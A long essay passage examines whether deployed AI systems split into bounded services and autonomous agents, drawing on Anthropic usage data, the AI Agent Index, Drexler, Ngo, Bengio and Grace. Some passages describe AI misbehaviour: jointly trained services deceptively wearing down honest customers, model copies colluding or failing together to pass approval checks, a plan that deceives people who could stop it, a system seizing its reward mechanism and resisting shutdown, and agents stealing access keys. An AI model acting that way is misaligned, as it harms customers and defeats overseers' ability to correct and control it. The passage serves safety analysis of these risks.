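But people who stop approving each step don't necessarily stop supervising. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but each rate is an average for people with similar experience, so the people who interrupt most may not be the ones who turned on auto-approval. Experienced users may also interrupt more partly because their projects are harder.

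Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It can move between levels of autonomy within a single session, working alone for a while and then waiting for a person to choose between two approaches. This is another reason to be careful about assigning each product a single level of autonomy.

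To cover a wider range of uses, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for minimal-complexity tasks and 67% of calls for high-complexity tasks.

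Claude made these judgements because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the data. When they checked its method against data they could read, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. The true share of supervised calls is therefore probably below 73%. However, a customer's employees may review an agent's work later, in a part of the system that Anthropic can't see.

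*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace, which found that people in large enterprises verify 69% of the decisions that agents make. This is similar to Anthropic's figure but does not confirm it, because Anthropic counted tool calls with a person somewhere in the exchange, and that person may not have checked anything.

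Asking users doesn't solve the problem either. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in one software organisation, 32 of the 33 respondents to one questionnaire said their agent could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. But the teams did not consistently specify which actions needed approval or how anyone monitored them. An agent that can run commands could be either the supervised loop or the long-running manager from the refund example.

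### Do products come in two kinds?

AI systems appear most clearly to fall into two groups in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 products as they stood at the end of 2025. The index uses Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, which run from 1, where the user directs the work, to 5, where the user can only observe.

| Type of product | Number | Usual level | A particular product |
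|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | ChatGPT Agent: 2 to 4 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Perplexity Comet: 4 to 5 |
| Enterprise platforms, during design | 13 | 1 to 2 | HubSpot Breeze: 1 to 3 |
| The same platforms, once deployed | 13 | 3 to 5 | HubSpot Breeze: 5 |

Chat applications usually take a set of actions and then wait for the next prompt. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, often continue until they finish, and users may have little opportunity to redirect them. A reader who saw only these first two rows might conclude that products come in two kinds.

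The rest of the table is harder to divide into two groups. ChatGPT Agent is a chat application, but its range of levels overlaps with that of the browser agents. It can visit websites for its user and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. Some chat products offer ordinary conversation at level 1 and a "deep research" mode at levels 3 to 5.

Enterprise platforms are the hardest systems to fit into a two-way split. On HubSpot Breeze, an employee sets up an agent by filling in a template and makes most of the decisions at this stage. Once deployed, the agent can start whenever a customer's record changes and finish without anybody approving its actions. The employee has a lot of control over what the agent does in general but almost none over what it does in any particular run. A single autonomy score for Breeze would therefore depend on whether the researchers were rating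 its setup or its operation after deployment.

The *Index* describes such platforms as typically workflow builders, with agentic actions at particular points. So they can combine a path set in advance with the highest level of autonomy, much like the fixed chain that pays for kettles.

Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, is hard to classify for a different reason. It has the highest autonomy in the *Index*, but it still does a bounded job. A user asks for something, Comet works on it, and the run ends. That makes it like a service, even though it chooses its own steps and its user can't easily steer it. Lassiter and Bent report that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which seems to contradict the level 5 ratings. The two sources probably define autonomy differently, since a system can finish one task without help and still depend on people to choose the next.

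The *Index* also can't show the full range of deployed systems, because its researchers set out to catalogue highly agentic ones. To qualify, a product had to reach at least level 2 in some form of use, make at least three tool calls without help, be able to make changes on a computer, and handle general-purpose tasks. These rules exclude single model calls, fixed chains, and agents that handle only a narrow task such as refunds, so a gap below the cutoff would come from the rules themselves.

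The *Index* may also miss systems at the highest levels, because it covers only publicly available products and not those that companies use internally. It relied on public documents and demonstrations rather than experiments, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The levels are therefore informed judgements about how products should behave, and customers may set up the products quite differently.

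### Do risky systems act more independently?

Systems might still fall into two groups if the dimensions rose together, so that systems with more freedom also did more dangerous work. Anthropic's sample of tool calls allows a partial check. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk (how much harm a mistake could do) and for autonomy (how independently the agent seemed to be working). Anthropic then clustered similar calls and averaged the scores in each cluster.

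| What the agent was doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking whether a computer system is healthy | 1.1 | 8.0 |

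The agents that moved chemicals and retrieved medical records did riskier work than those that sent reminders, but had less autonomy. These examples come from the extremes of the data, so they can't establish how strongly risk and autonomy are related overall, but they do show that riskier work doesn't always come with more autonomy. Across the sample, most actions were low-risk, while autonomy varied more widely. The combination of high risk and high autonomy was rare but did occur.

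Anthropic believes many cases like the stolen keys were security tests, although they look alarming. It also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. Claude gave the trades a risk score of only 2.2, but if they were real, they resemble the hard case Drexler singled out, a system told to make as much money as possible.

There are three reasons to treat the scores cautiously. Anthropic was using Claude to judge Claude's own behaviour for Anthropic's customers. Claude relied on general judgement, without fixed criteria for each number, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for measuring how autonomous any one action was. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, partly because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls for one job.

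Averaging can also hide a split into two groups. Suppose half of the calls in a category scored 2 for autonomy and half scored 8. The category would appear at 5, even though none of its calls scored 5. The spread of averages is therefore weaker evidence for a continuum than it looks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides evidence from outside Anthropic. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The paper sorts the tools by whether they let an agent read information, reason about it, or act by changing something outside itself.

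Action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% over those 16 months. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, though some could make financial transactions.

This is evidence about efficacy, not autonomy. As Stein points out, an agent's tools determine what it can do, while its settings determine how often it has to ask for approval. The supervised loop and the long-running manager use the same refund tool. Stein also approximated use by counting downloads. That count includes a developer who installs a payment tool and never runs it, but may exclude a company that runs a private copy a million times.

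Still, the shift matters for the two-way split because systems can gain much more power to change things while people keep approving their actions, or while most of their turns stay short. Someone watching only for rising autonomy would miss this, but treating every powerful tool as a sign of the agents world would be an overreaction.

### One cluster, two or a spread?

The data fit one large cluster of short or closely checked work, with a long tail of more independent runs, better than they fit two separate groups. The scores for tool calls look more like a spread than two groups. Approval settings and the contrast between chat and browser products suggest two groups, but neither division matches the one between the services world and the agents world. A user can auto-approve an agent's actions and still monitor it closely, and a browser agent at the highest level can still have a bounded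 job.

Researchers can also create two groups by how they record data. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the newsletter jellyfishresearch, uses a threshold to categorise coding agents by turn length and human involvement, and concentrates on the longest turns. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 reported incidents into low and high autonomy to compare how failures differ. Both methods are sensible for answering particular questions, but a yes-or-no label produces two groups whatever the systems are like, just as labelling schoolchildren "tall" or "short" would.

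This evidence doesn't rule out two groups. Nobody has taken a random sample of all deployed systems and measured each one's autonomy. The studies are weakest on non-interactive use and use inside companies, which is where a separate group of highly autonomous systems would be. The most recent coding data stops in April 2026, and the survey of production systems ended in October 2025, a long time ago in this field.

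A defender of the two-way split could also accept the single cluster but place it in the services world. Most of these systems do bounded jobs for people who decide what happens next, and the long tail consists mainly of longer bounded jobs. This reading is fair and fits Drexler's own account well, since he expected agents to be common and mostly to have bounded jobs. But safety work for a services world would then have to cover agents that choose dozens of steps, change files and spend money, which most people wouldn't expect from the name.

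Most importantly for a safety budget, a small share of uses can account for a large share of expected harm. Claude judged only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample to be irreversible, or 8 in every 1,000. If mistakes were equally likely in all 1,000, those 8 would still account for more than half of the expected harm if a mistake in one of them did more than 124 times as much damage as a mistake in one of the others. A difference that large is easy to imagine. An agent that pays for the same kettle twice costs the shop £30, while one that emails the whole customer list to a stranger could put it out of business.

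The same reasoning applies to autonomy. If a few very independent systems could do enormous damage, planners would be right to concentrate on them even if nearly all use is in the middle of the range. But if harm comes mainly from ordinary mistakes repeated millions of times, the middle deserves more attention. Incident counts can't settle this because, as *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* warns, they reflect which failures people documented, not how often failures happen. Developers publish little that would help. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of its 30 products have frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those have public safety evaluations of the agent itself.

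## Can bounded services add up to an agent?

Even if every developer evaluated its own agents thoroughly, the evaluations could miss what happens when systems work together. Suppose the shop with the cracked kettles buys four AI services. One answers complaints, one forecasts sales, one sets prices and one orders stock. Each does a bounded job and then stops, but they pass results to one another all day. Together they run most of the business while the owner reads a weekly summary.

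Each part is a service. The whole chooses and carries out a series of actions towards the goal of making a profit, and nobody directs it step by step, so it is also an agent. Conversely, a coding agent that chooses hundreds of its own steps can be one stage in a workflow whose order a programmer fixed.

A system can therefore be a set of services at one level and an agent at another. The harder question is whether a group of bounded services could together come to pursue an open-ended goal against people's wishes, which is what makes the agents world frightening.

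### Why a group need not behave like one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler attacked the common assumption that a group of very capable, rational AI systems would behave like a single powerful agent.

Drexler began with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that if an agent's choices meet certain conditions of consistency, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, where utility is a number assigned to each outcome. Drexler pointed out that these conditions are easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, since it has no chance to contradict itself. A translation program can be perfectly rational in this sense and have no plans beyond the current sentence.

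The theorem also covers single agents, and consistency among the members of a group doesn't guarantee consistency in the group. Suppose three services vote on what to offer a customer:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refund | Replacement | Repair |
| B | Replacement | Repair | Refund |
| C | Repair | Refund | Replacement |

The group prefers a refund to a replacement, a replacement to a repair, and a repair to a refund, each by two votes to one. No utilities fit these choices, because each option would need a higher number than the next in the cycle. This voting paradox is much older than AI. Drexler makes the more general point that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents, and that rational agents can settle on a result when another would be better for some of them and worse for none.

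He considered this lack of unity useful. One service can propose a plan while others check it for faults, and a person can consult one service without the rest, or consult a competing one. Modeling the group as a single agent leaves out those options.

This is a good argument that a group of services need not act as one agent, but it doesn't show that a group won't. The shop's owner could end the voting circle by giving one service the final say, and the group's choices would then be as consistent as that service's. A group can also do a lot of harm without having consistent preferences.

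Drexler accepted much of this. He took the risk of unintended agent-like behaviour seriously, partly because evolution had produced powerful agents from simpler creatures. He expected services to interact badly quite often, which would give researchers practice before they dealt with anything very powerful. He also wanted some researchers to study how to design stable and transparent systems, and others to study agents so that designers could recognise the behaviour they were trying to avoid.

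### Pressure to merge

Ngo thinks a system of services would be much more like a single agent than Drexler claims. In *Comments on CAIS*, he imagines a company where one AI system recommends strategy, another carries it out, and the chief executive can no longer improve on either. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and might consolidate its narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

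If the services instead stay separate, an overseer still has to combine them when a new task comes along. Ngo argues that this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably training on very long tasks, to complete a complex plan. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. The long-running manager that hands out refund cases is also an overseer, but its job is far narrower than the one Ngo has in mind.

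Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about whether such a design could compete with a unified one, which depends on how well complex work divides into parts. Ngo gives writing his own essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide well. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he can't see how separate services would divide that work. People also use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks, so one system with those abilities might be cheaper than many separate services.

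Drexler argues that dividing the work lets parts learn things the whole would rarely encounter. A system that learns to drive only from roads will see few children chasing balls, while a component that models human behaviour could learn about them from playgrounds. The production systems that Pan and colleagues examined mostly used structured workflows, which supports his view for now. But today's developers know how to make those systems reliable, so they are weak evidence about much more capable ones.

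Ngo also warns against defining "service" too broadly. Drexler's safety argument depends on each service performing a specific, known task. If any useful computation counts as a service, then each lobe of the human brain is one, yet people are plainly agents.

A 2019 LessWrong discussion of Drexler's report raised the same difficulty with just two parts. One participant described a planner that runs for an hour and returns a plan, and an executor that carries out the next step of any plan it receives. Both are bounded, but together they could tackle almost any long task. The participant claimed that the pair would not pursue the intermediate aims that worry theorists of AI agents, such as avoiding shutdown.

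A critic asked what would happen if someone asked for a plan to cure cancer. The one-hour limit applies to the planner's thinking, not to the plan, which could include deceiving anyone who might stop it. A person could read the plan and reject it, but the critic imagined somebody in a hurry removing that step and letting the planner write for the executor alone. The participant conceded the point but still felt that the danger would be easier to handle if it lay in the plan and not in the services themselves, though he or she couldn't quite say why. The safety of the pair therefore depends heavily on whether someone reads the plan, and limiting each service doesn't ensure that anyone will.

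### When the parts train together

A participant in the same discussion proposed treating the choice between separate services and a unified agent as a matter of degree. Suppose a text classifier, a phone's autocorrect and a translator all use the same language service. Developers could use errors from all three to improve the language service, so that the four learn together. They could train some groups of services jointly and leave others separate, which gives a spectrum from fully modular systems to networks trained end to end, as one unit. The participant also conjectured that a network trained end to end would be equivalent to some utility-maximising agent, but gave no proof.

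Joint training can give a system of services an objective that none of the services had separately. Suppose 100 honest customers each complain about a £30 kettle. A sorting service either approves the refund at once or asks for proof, and a writing service composes the letter. The developers first train the sorter to match employees' decisions and, separately, the writer to produce letters that readers find clear. Then they retrain both together to minimise the total that the shop pays out.

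| What the sorter does | What the writer does | Customers who get a refund | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves at once | Writes clearly | 100 | £3,000 |
| Asks for proof | Writes clearly | 90 | £2,700 |
| Asks for proof | Writes confusingly | 50 | £1,500 |

Training makes small changes to both services and keeps those that improve the score.

1. The sorter starts asking for proof. Ten customers don't bother to send it, and the shop saves £300.
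2. The wording of the request now affects the score. When the writer's letters become confusing, another 40 customers give up, which saves a further £1,200.
3. The confusing letters make it more worthwhile to ask for proof. Each request used to save £3 on average and now saves £15, so training pushes the sorter harder towards asking.

Together, the two services now wear down honest customers, although nobody told either one to do that. An inspector who examined each service separately might not notice, because asking for proof is often reasonable and a confusing letter just looks badly written.

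When services exchange numbers that can vary smoothly, programmers can calculate the adjustments directly. Let *a* be a setting in the sorter, *x* the sorter's output, *y* the writer's output and *J* the joint score. If the sorter affects the score only through the writer, then

dJ/da = dJ/dy × dy/dx × dx/da.

The middle term on the right measures how the writer's output responds to the sorter's output, so how the sorter changes depends on what the writer does with that output. For yes-or-no choices like these, developers can use trial-and-error methods.

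Joint training doesn't by itself produce an open-ended goal. The score in this example covers one batch of refunds, so the system gains nothing by planning for next year. It would have more reason to plan ahead if the developers scored it on profit over ten years. Participants in the 2019 discussion also came to ask separately how tightly developers would integrate the parts, and then whether a tightly integrated system would pursue long-term goals. One participant expected modular systems to come first on any given task and integrated ones to overtake them as computing power and data grew, but was much less sure that the integrated ones would have long-term goals.

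Drexler doubted that developers could train a truly general system end to end, because it would need one objective that suited driving, conversation and AI research equally well. He also expected few useful direct links between skills as different as organic chemistry and ancient Greek. But a shop can get a similar result without training its services together. If the owner keeps replacing whichever service costs the most money, the remaining services will tend to fit together in ways that raise profit, much as if they had been trained together to do so.

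### Services that share a model

Bounded services might also cooperate against the people who use them. Drexler listed conditions that would make this easier or harder.

| Condition | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one system refuses to join in | The others can carry on | The attempt fails |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different or opposed |
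| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with most actions hidden |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Common to all the systems | Incomplete |

He thought designers of question-answering systems could easily create the conditions in the right-hand column, and would often want to anyway. Several different systems would propose answers, different critics would check them, and none would remember earlier questions.

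Language models make the third row harder to satisfy. Drexler had pictured specialised systems for different jobs. When he revisited his report in 2023, he acknowledged that one general technology now provided translation, conversation, search and programming. He still believed the world looked like a services world so far, but he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though he saw little extra value in them. He had also argued that a unified agent would be more complicated to develop, but a single model with so many abilities weakened that argument considerably.

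If a company's services are all the same model with different instructions, they are likely to share its weaknesses. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes how one misleading prompt or unusual case could make every agent fail at once. Without colluding, they would all reach the same wrong answer with high confidence, and the person in charge would take their agreement as a successful check. For example, if three copies of a model must each approve a payment but the same trick fools all three, they give little more protection than one.

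Drexler answered in 2023 that developers can make copies of a model behave differently through further training and instructions, and don't have to give them lasting memory or a way to communicate. That is true, but customers often want agents that remember things and talk to one another. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents running separately in an evaluation acted together, so starting agents separately does not guarantee that they will stay separate.

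### General ability from limited parts

A group can also have abilities that none of its members has. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on Drexler's model to argue that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general. They give the example of a financial report. One agent gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to find trends, and a fourth assigns these jobs and writes the summary.

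The example is modest, since a single agent with a search tool and a code tool could do all of this. The economic argument is stronger. The most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses will often prefer a cheaper, specialised one that is good enough, and developers will work on directing each task to the right agent. This would still be partly true even if single models became general.

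Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, as agents slowly accumulate skills, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better way of coordinating them. In the sudden case, the group would become far more capable without any change to its members, so tests of individual agents would not reveal it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the patchwork idea, also notes that verifying each agent does not assure the safety of the whole system. To detect such a change, Tomašev and colleagues would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

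They also describe a hybrid in which the agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow jobs, such as physical work, so the people would be the bounded services.

Their proposed safeguards come in four layers:

- *Market design* sets the rules under which agents trade with one another. The agents would work in a sandbox, a controlled environment with guarded connections to the outside. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity if transactions surged, and an agent that took on a high-stakes task would put down a deposit and lose it if an overseer found malice or negligence.
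- *Baseline agent safety* sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resisting manipulation and letting authorised people stop it.
- *Monitoring and oversight* uses trained people and software to watch the whole network and investigate failures.
- *Regulation* covers legal liability, insurance and limits on how much power one group of agents can accumulate.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. A market of agents is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, and every connection that allows this could also let harm out. The agents could produce more decisions than human reviewers can check. Safer agents may be slower and more expensive, and so lose business. Whoever controls the central machinery could misuse it. They add that many of the measures still need to be developed.

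The layers also give strong protection only if they tend to fail for different reasons. If the trading agents, the automated judges and the monitoring software all run on similar models, they may fail together. The market rules also require somebody in a position to set them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which developed the sandbox idea, points out that an unplanned and fully open sandbox would simply be AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy, and calls this the default trajectory.

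### Harm that needs no agent

Some of the most serious possible harms could occur without any single system or group acting as an agent. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single human or machine agency causing it. He calls a process "agent-agnostic" if it continues in much the same way regardless of who carries out its parts, and gives wars and economies as examples.

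In one set of stories, companies automate themselves completely and trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else. Competition drives this, because if one company holds back, another takes its place. The commenter tkgilbert explains that such outcomes make more sense in terms of market structure and roles, such as producer and consumer, than in terms of what any particular firm does.

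A critic of the production web asked where it goes wrong. If each company's AI systems faithfully serve its shareholders, a fully automated and efficient company should still use its resources for their benefit. This is a strong objection to the claim that competition alone would be fatal, though it is less reassuring for people who own no shares.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes what could happen to those people. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies grow coffee and deliver it to shops because people have money to buy it, which they get mainly by working. If AI replaces most of that work, companies will have less reason to produce what people need. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will also have less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that gain from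 the change can use their wealth to protect it. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

People could still receive income from investments or from the state. Kulveit and colleagues think people might then live well while losing their influence over what the economy does. How bad the outcome is would depend on politics and ownership as well as on AI. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in such gradual scenarios, and observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

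Bounded services could cause this harm as easily as autonomous agents could, because a worker loses the same wage either way. A finer scale of autonomy would therefore be no better than the two-way split at identifying it. Much of the remedy proposed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concerns how societies adopt AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

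### Assigning a network to one world

Before planners can assign a system to the services world or the agents world, they have to decide what counts as one system. The kettle shop's pricing service belongs in the services world, but the four services that run the shop look more like an agent when taken together. A market of thousands of such competing shops is neither a service nor an agent, yet it could do more damage than any single shop.

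Each choice calls for different safety work. The pricing service needs a well-specified task, the group needs someone who can inspect its joint objective and stop it, and the market may need rules on competition. A plan that classifies the shop as "services" because each product is bounded could fund only the first of these.

Composition also calls into question how people usually divide some risks between the two worlds. An overseer or a jointly trained network could cause loss of control, which people usually associate with the agents world, even if every product on sale is a bounded service. Agents can also displace workers, although people usually associate structural harm, such as lost jobs, with the services world.

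A defender of the split could say that we are in the agents world once any system or group of systems pursues open-ended goals that people can't easily correct. This definition is coherent and doesn't require labeling every product. But inspecting products one at a time wouldn't show which world we are in, and connecting existing services could change the answer.

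## Does danger rise gradually with autonomy, or jump?

The danger from AI might jump even if systems differ only by small degrees in autonomy, efficacy and everything else. The harm they can do might stay modest up to some threshold and become enormous beyond it, much as a slowly rising river does no damage until it overflows its banks. Planners would then have a good reason to sort systems into two groups and pay less attention to differences within each group.

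The best case for keeping the two-way split is that danger jumps at a threshold, even though systems vary by degree. Three arguments for such a threshold come from separate literatures. None was meant to defend a two-scenario plan, and the threshold is in a different place in each.

### Goals that reach far ahead

The oldest argument concerns convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or staying switched on. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, explains the reasoning before criticising it. It needs five premises:

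1. The system pursues its goal consistently, so it takes any opportunity that would help.
2. The goal gives weight to results far in the future.
3. Extra resources would help with almost any goal of this kind, and so would staying switched on.
4. The system is capable enough to get these things even if people object.
5. Its goal differs from what people want, so they lose when it succeeds.

Goals can conflict without being hostile. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but they will compete if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

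The second premise separates long-range goals from bounded tasks. Someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend that time raising money to play better chess. Likewise, Drexler's bounded services have little reason to gather resources.

Some arithmetic shows how a gradual change could produce a jump. Suppose a system can spend 20 hours getting access to more computing power, which will then save it half an hour a day. If it works towards its goal for *T* days, the extra power is worth getting when

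0.5 × T > 20,

or when *T* is more than 40 days. A system with a 39-day job should ignore the opportunity and one with a 41-day job should take it. With a ten-year goal, the system would save about 1,800 hours. The length of the goal varies smoothly, but the best choice flips at 40 days.

But each opportunity takes a different amount of effort and brings a different benefit, so the flip comes at a different point for each. Locking a file so that no other program can interrupt might prove worthwhile within minutes, while buying a data centre might take years. Across many opportunities, resource-seeking could grow gradually as goals get longer.

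A defender of the threshold could reply that catastrophe depends on one very large opportunity, taking control away from people altogether. A system that would probably fail has no reason to try, but it might gain one quite suddenly once its chance of success was high enough. The threshold would then depend on capability as well as the length of the goal, and the system's earlier behaviour might give little warning. This is a serious reply, but it still requires the first premise, that the system pursues its goal consistently.

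### Intelligence without agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, draw the line between understanding the world and acting on it. Their first premise is that the two can be separated. For example, a system could predict how a swindler will behave without swindling anyone.

Their second premise is that nobody knows how to give an agent goals that reliably avoid unwanted behaviour. One problem is *goal misspecification*, where the stated goal leaves room for a bad interpretation. For example, an agent told to reduce a shop's complaints might hide the complaints form. Another is *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system learns the wrong goal but behaves well in training and testing. An agent meant to satisfy customers might instead learn to close cases, and nobody would notice as long as cases closed only when customers were satisfied.

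The third premise is that an agent with superhuman abilities and a bad goal could permanently escape human control. Bengio and colleagues admit that the probability of this is very hard to estimate. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back when the worst outcome is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They conclude that developers should build powerful AI without agency.

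They also describe a mechanism that could produce a real jump. Developers often train systems with a reward, a score that goes up when the system does well. While the system can't interfere with the score, the best way to raise it is to do the job. If the system becomes able to take over the scoring mechanism, the best strategy is to do that and then stop anyone from switching the system off. The best strategy therefore changes abruptly when tampering becomes feasible, even if the system's abilities grew gradually. This assumes that the trained system maximises its reward, but it might instead learn habits that usually earn reward.

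Their alternative, *Scientist AI*, would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities. They propose using it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to pursue the idea, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported.

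The latest development is a formal safety argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). It analyses one component, the Predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability. Their design has three stages.

The first stage separates claims from facts. If a newspaper reports that a bridge is safe, the data will record that the newspaper said so but leave open whether the bridge is safe. The Predictor should then treat people's statements, including those about what they want, as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to copy.

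The second stage trains the Predictor to fit a fixed set of data. Nothing that happens after someone uses an answer affects the training, a property called *consequence invariance*. Developers usually train chatbots partly on whether people like the answers, which can encourage flattery, but the Predictor's training would not reward it.

In the third stage, a scaffold determines whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer, then compares the logarithms of the odds. For example, if the probability of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:98, and their logarithm rises by about 0.7. If the limit on this rise is 0.5, the scaffold withholds the answer.

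Bengio and colleagues then prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm despite this guardrail, the Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose a disaster required 20 particular underestimates, each with a one in ten chance of arising by accident. If they were independent, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. Training never rewards this pattern, so it wouldn't push the Predictor toward it. These numbers are only illustrative, and they depend heavily on independence. A single gap in the data about laboratory accidents, for example, could cause all 20 errors at once. The proof doesn't cover a gap like that, because it measures danger by what someone could reasonably infer from the data.

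The design is also unfinished. The 2026 paper states what the first stage has to achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on a discussion forum, predicts that Scientist AI would run into the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI.

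If the argument is right, it supports a sharp line between training that rewards a system for the effects of its answers and training that doesn't, rather than between services and agents. A translation service that learned from customers' ratings would be on the dangerous side, even though each job ends when it delivers the text. The Predictor would be on the other side, but it could still become part of an agent, because the design puts any agency the system needs into the scaffold. LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions.

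In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also suggest ways to make agents less dangerous without removing their agency, such as limiting an agent's knowledge to one field, reducing the range of its actions, or making it plan over a shorter period. Developers can do each of these to varying degrees, so even these advocates of non-agentic AI see some value in intermediate positions.

### Removing the confirmation step

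The third argument comes from a legal paper, *Mind the Gap*, in which Osmond and Jego (2026) survey eleven legal and policy frameworks for AI and accuse several of a "levels of autonomy" fallacy. The European Union's AI Act, for example, refers to systems with "varying levels of autonomy". Osmond and Jego, postgraduate researchers at a law centre and an engineering school, think this wording misdescribes how developers build agents.

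They start from the loop that a scaffold runs around a language model:

1. The scaffold asks the model for text.
2. It reads the text as a command.
3. It carries out the command in another program, such as a customer database.
4. It adds the result to the model's next input and starts again, until some condition ends the loop.

If nobody has to confirm the command between the second and third steps, the model's text leads directly to action. Osmond and Jego conclude that an agent has a different structure from a chatbot and isn't just a chatbot with somewhat less human supervision.

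This matters for regulation because a regulator who tests only the model will miss what the loop allows it to do. An old, small model that can rewrite a live database may be more dangerous than a state-of-the-art model that only writes text.

However, they treat adding a loop and removing the confirmation step as one change, and the kettle shop's refund designs show that these are separate decisions. The supervised loop needs approval for payments, while the fixed chain has no loop but makes them without approval. If the danger comes from the loop, the supervised loop is on the dangerous side of the line, but if it comes from the missing confirmation, the fixed chain is.

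Their own descriptions also allow for degrees. They call one system "highly agentic" and write that another may have "very limited real-world agency". They add that the capacity to do harm depends on tool permissions as well as on the loop. Permissions can range from reading one file to controlling a company's bank account, so although adding the loop makes a system different in kind, its danger still varies by degree.

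### Weaker kinds of goal

Grace mainly disputes the first premise of the instrumental convergence argument. The argument works for a system that always does whatever maximises some measure of success, but no physical system can do this because the calculations are too demanding. Real systems are at best what she calls pseudo-agents, which push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it.

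Grace thinks pseudo-agents lie on something like a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, and a thermostat that also controls the windows is further along. Near the other end is a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by renovating the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Many useful systems could stay far from that extreme. She describes a house-tidying robot that runs on a huge number of rules, each linking a situation to a movement. It would tidy a familiar house reliably, but it would not search for strange new ways to make the house tidy.

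Customers may prefer systems like this. If a system that pursues its goal relentlessly tends to cause trouble whenever somebody states the goal slightly wrong, it will cause small problems for its owner long before it could cause a catastrophe. Grace therefore expects the market to settle on systems that are less relentless than they could be, but more relentless than is good for society, because some of the harm will fall on people other than the owner.

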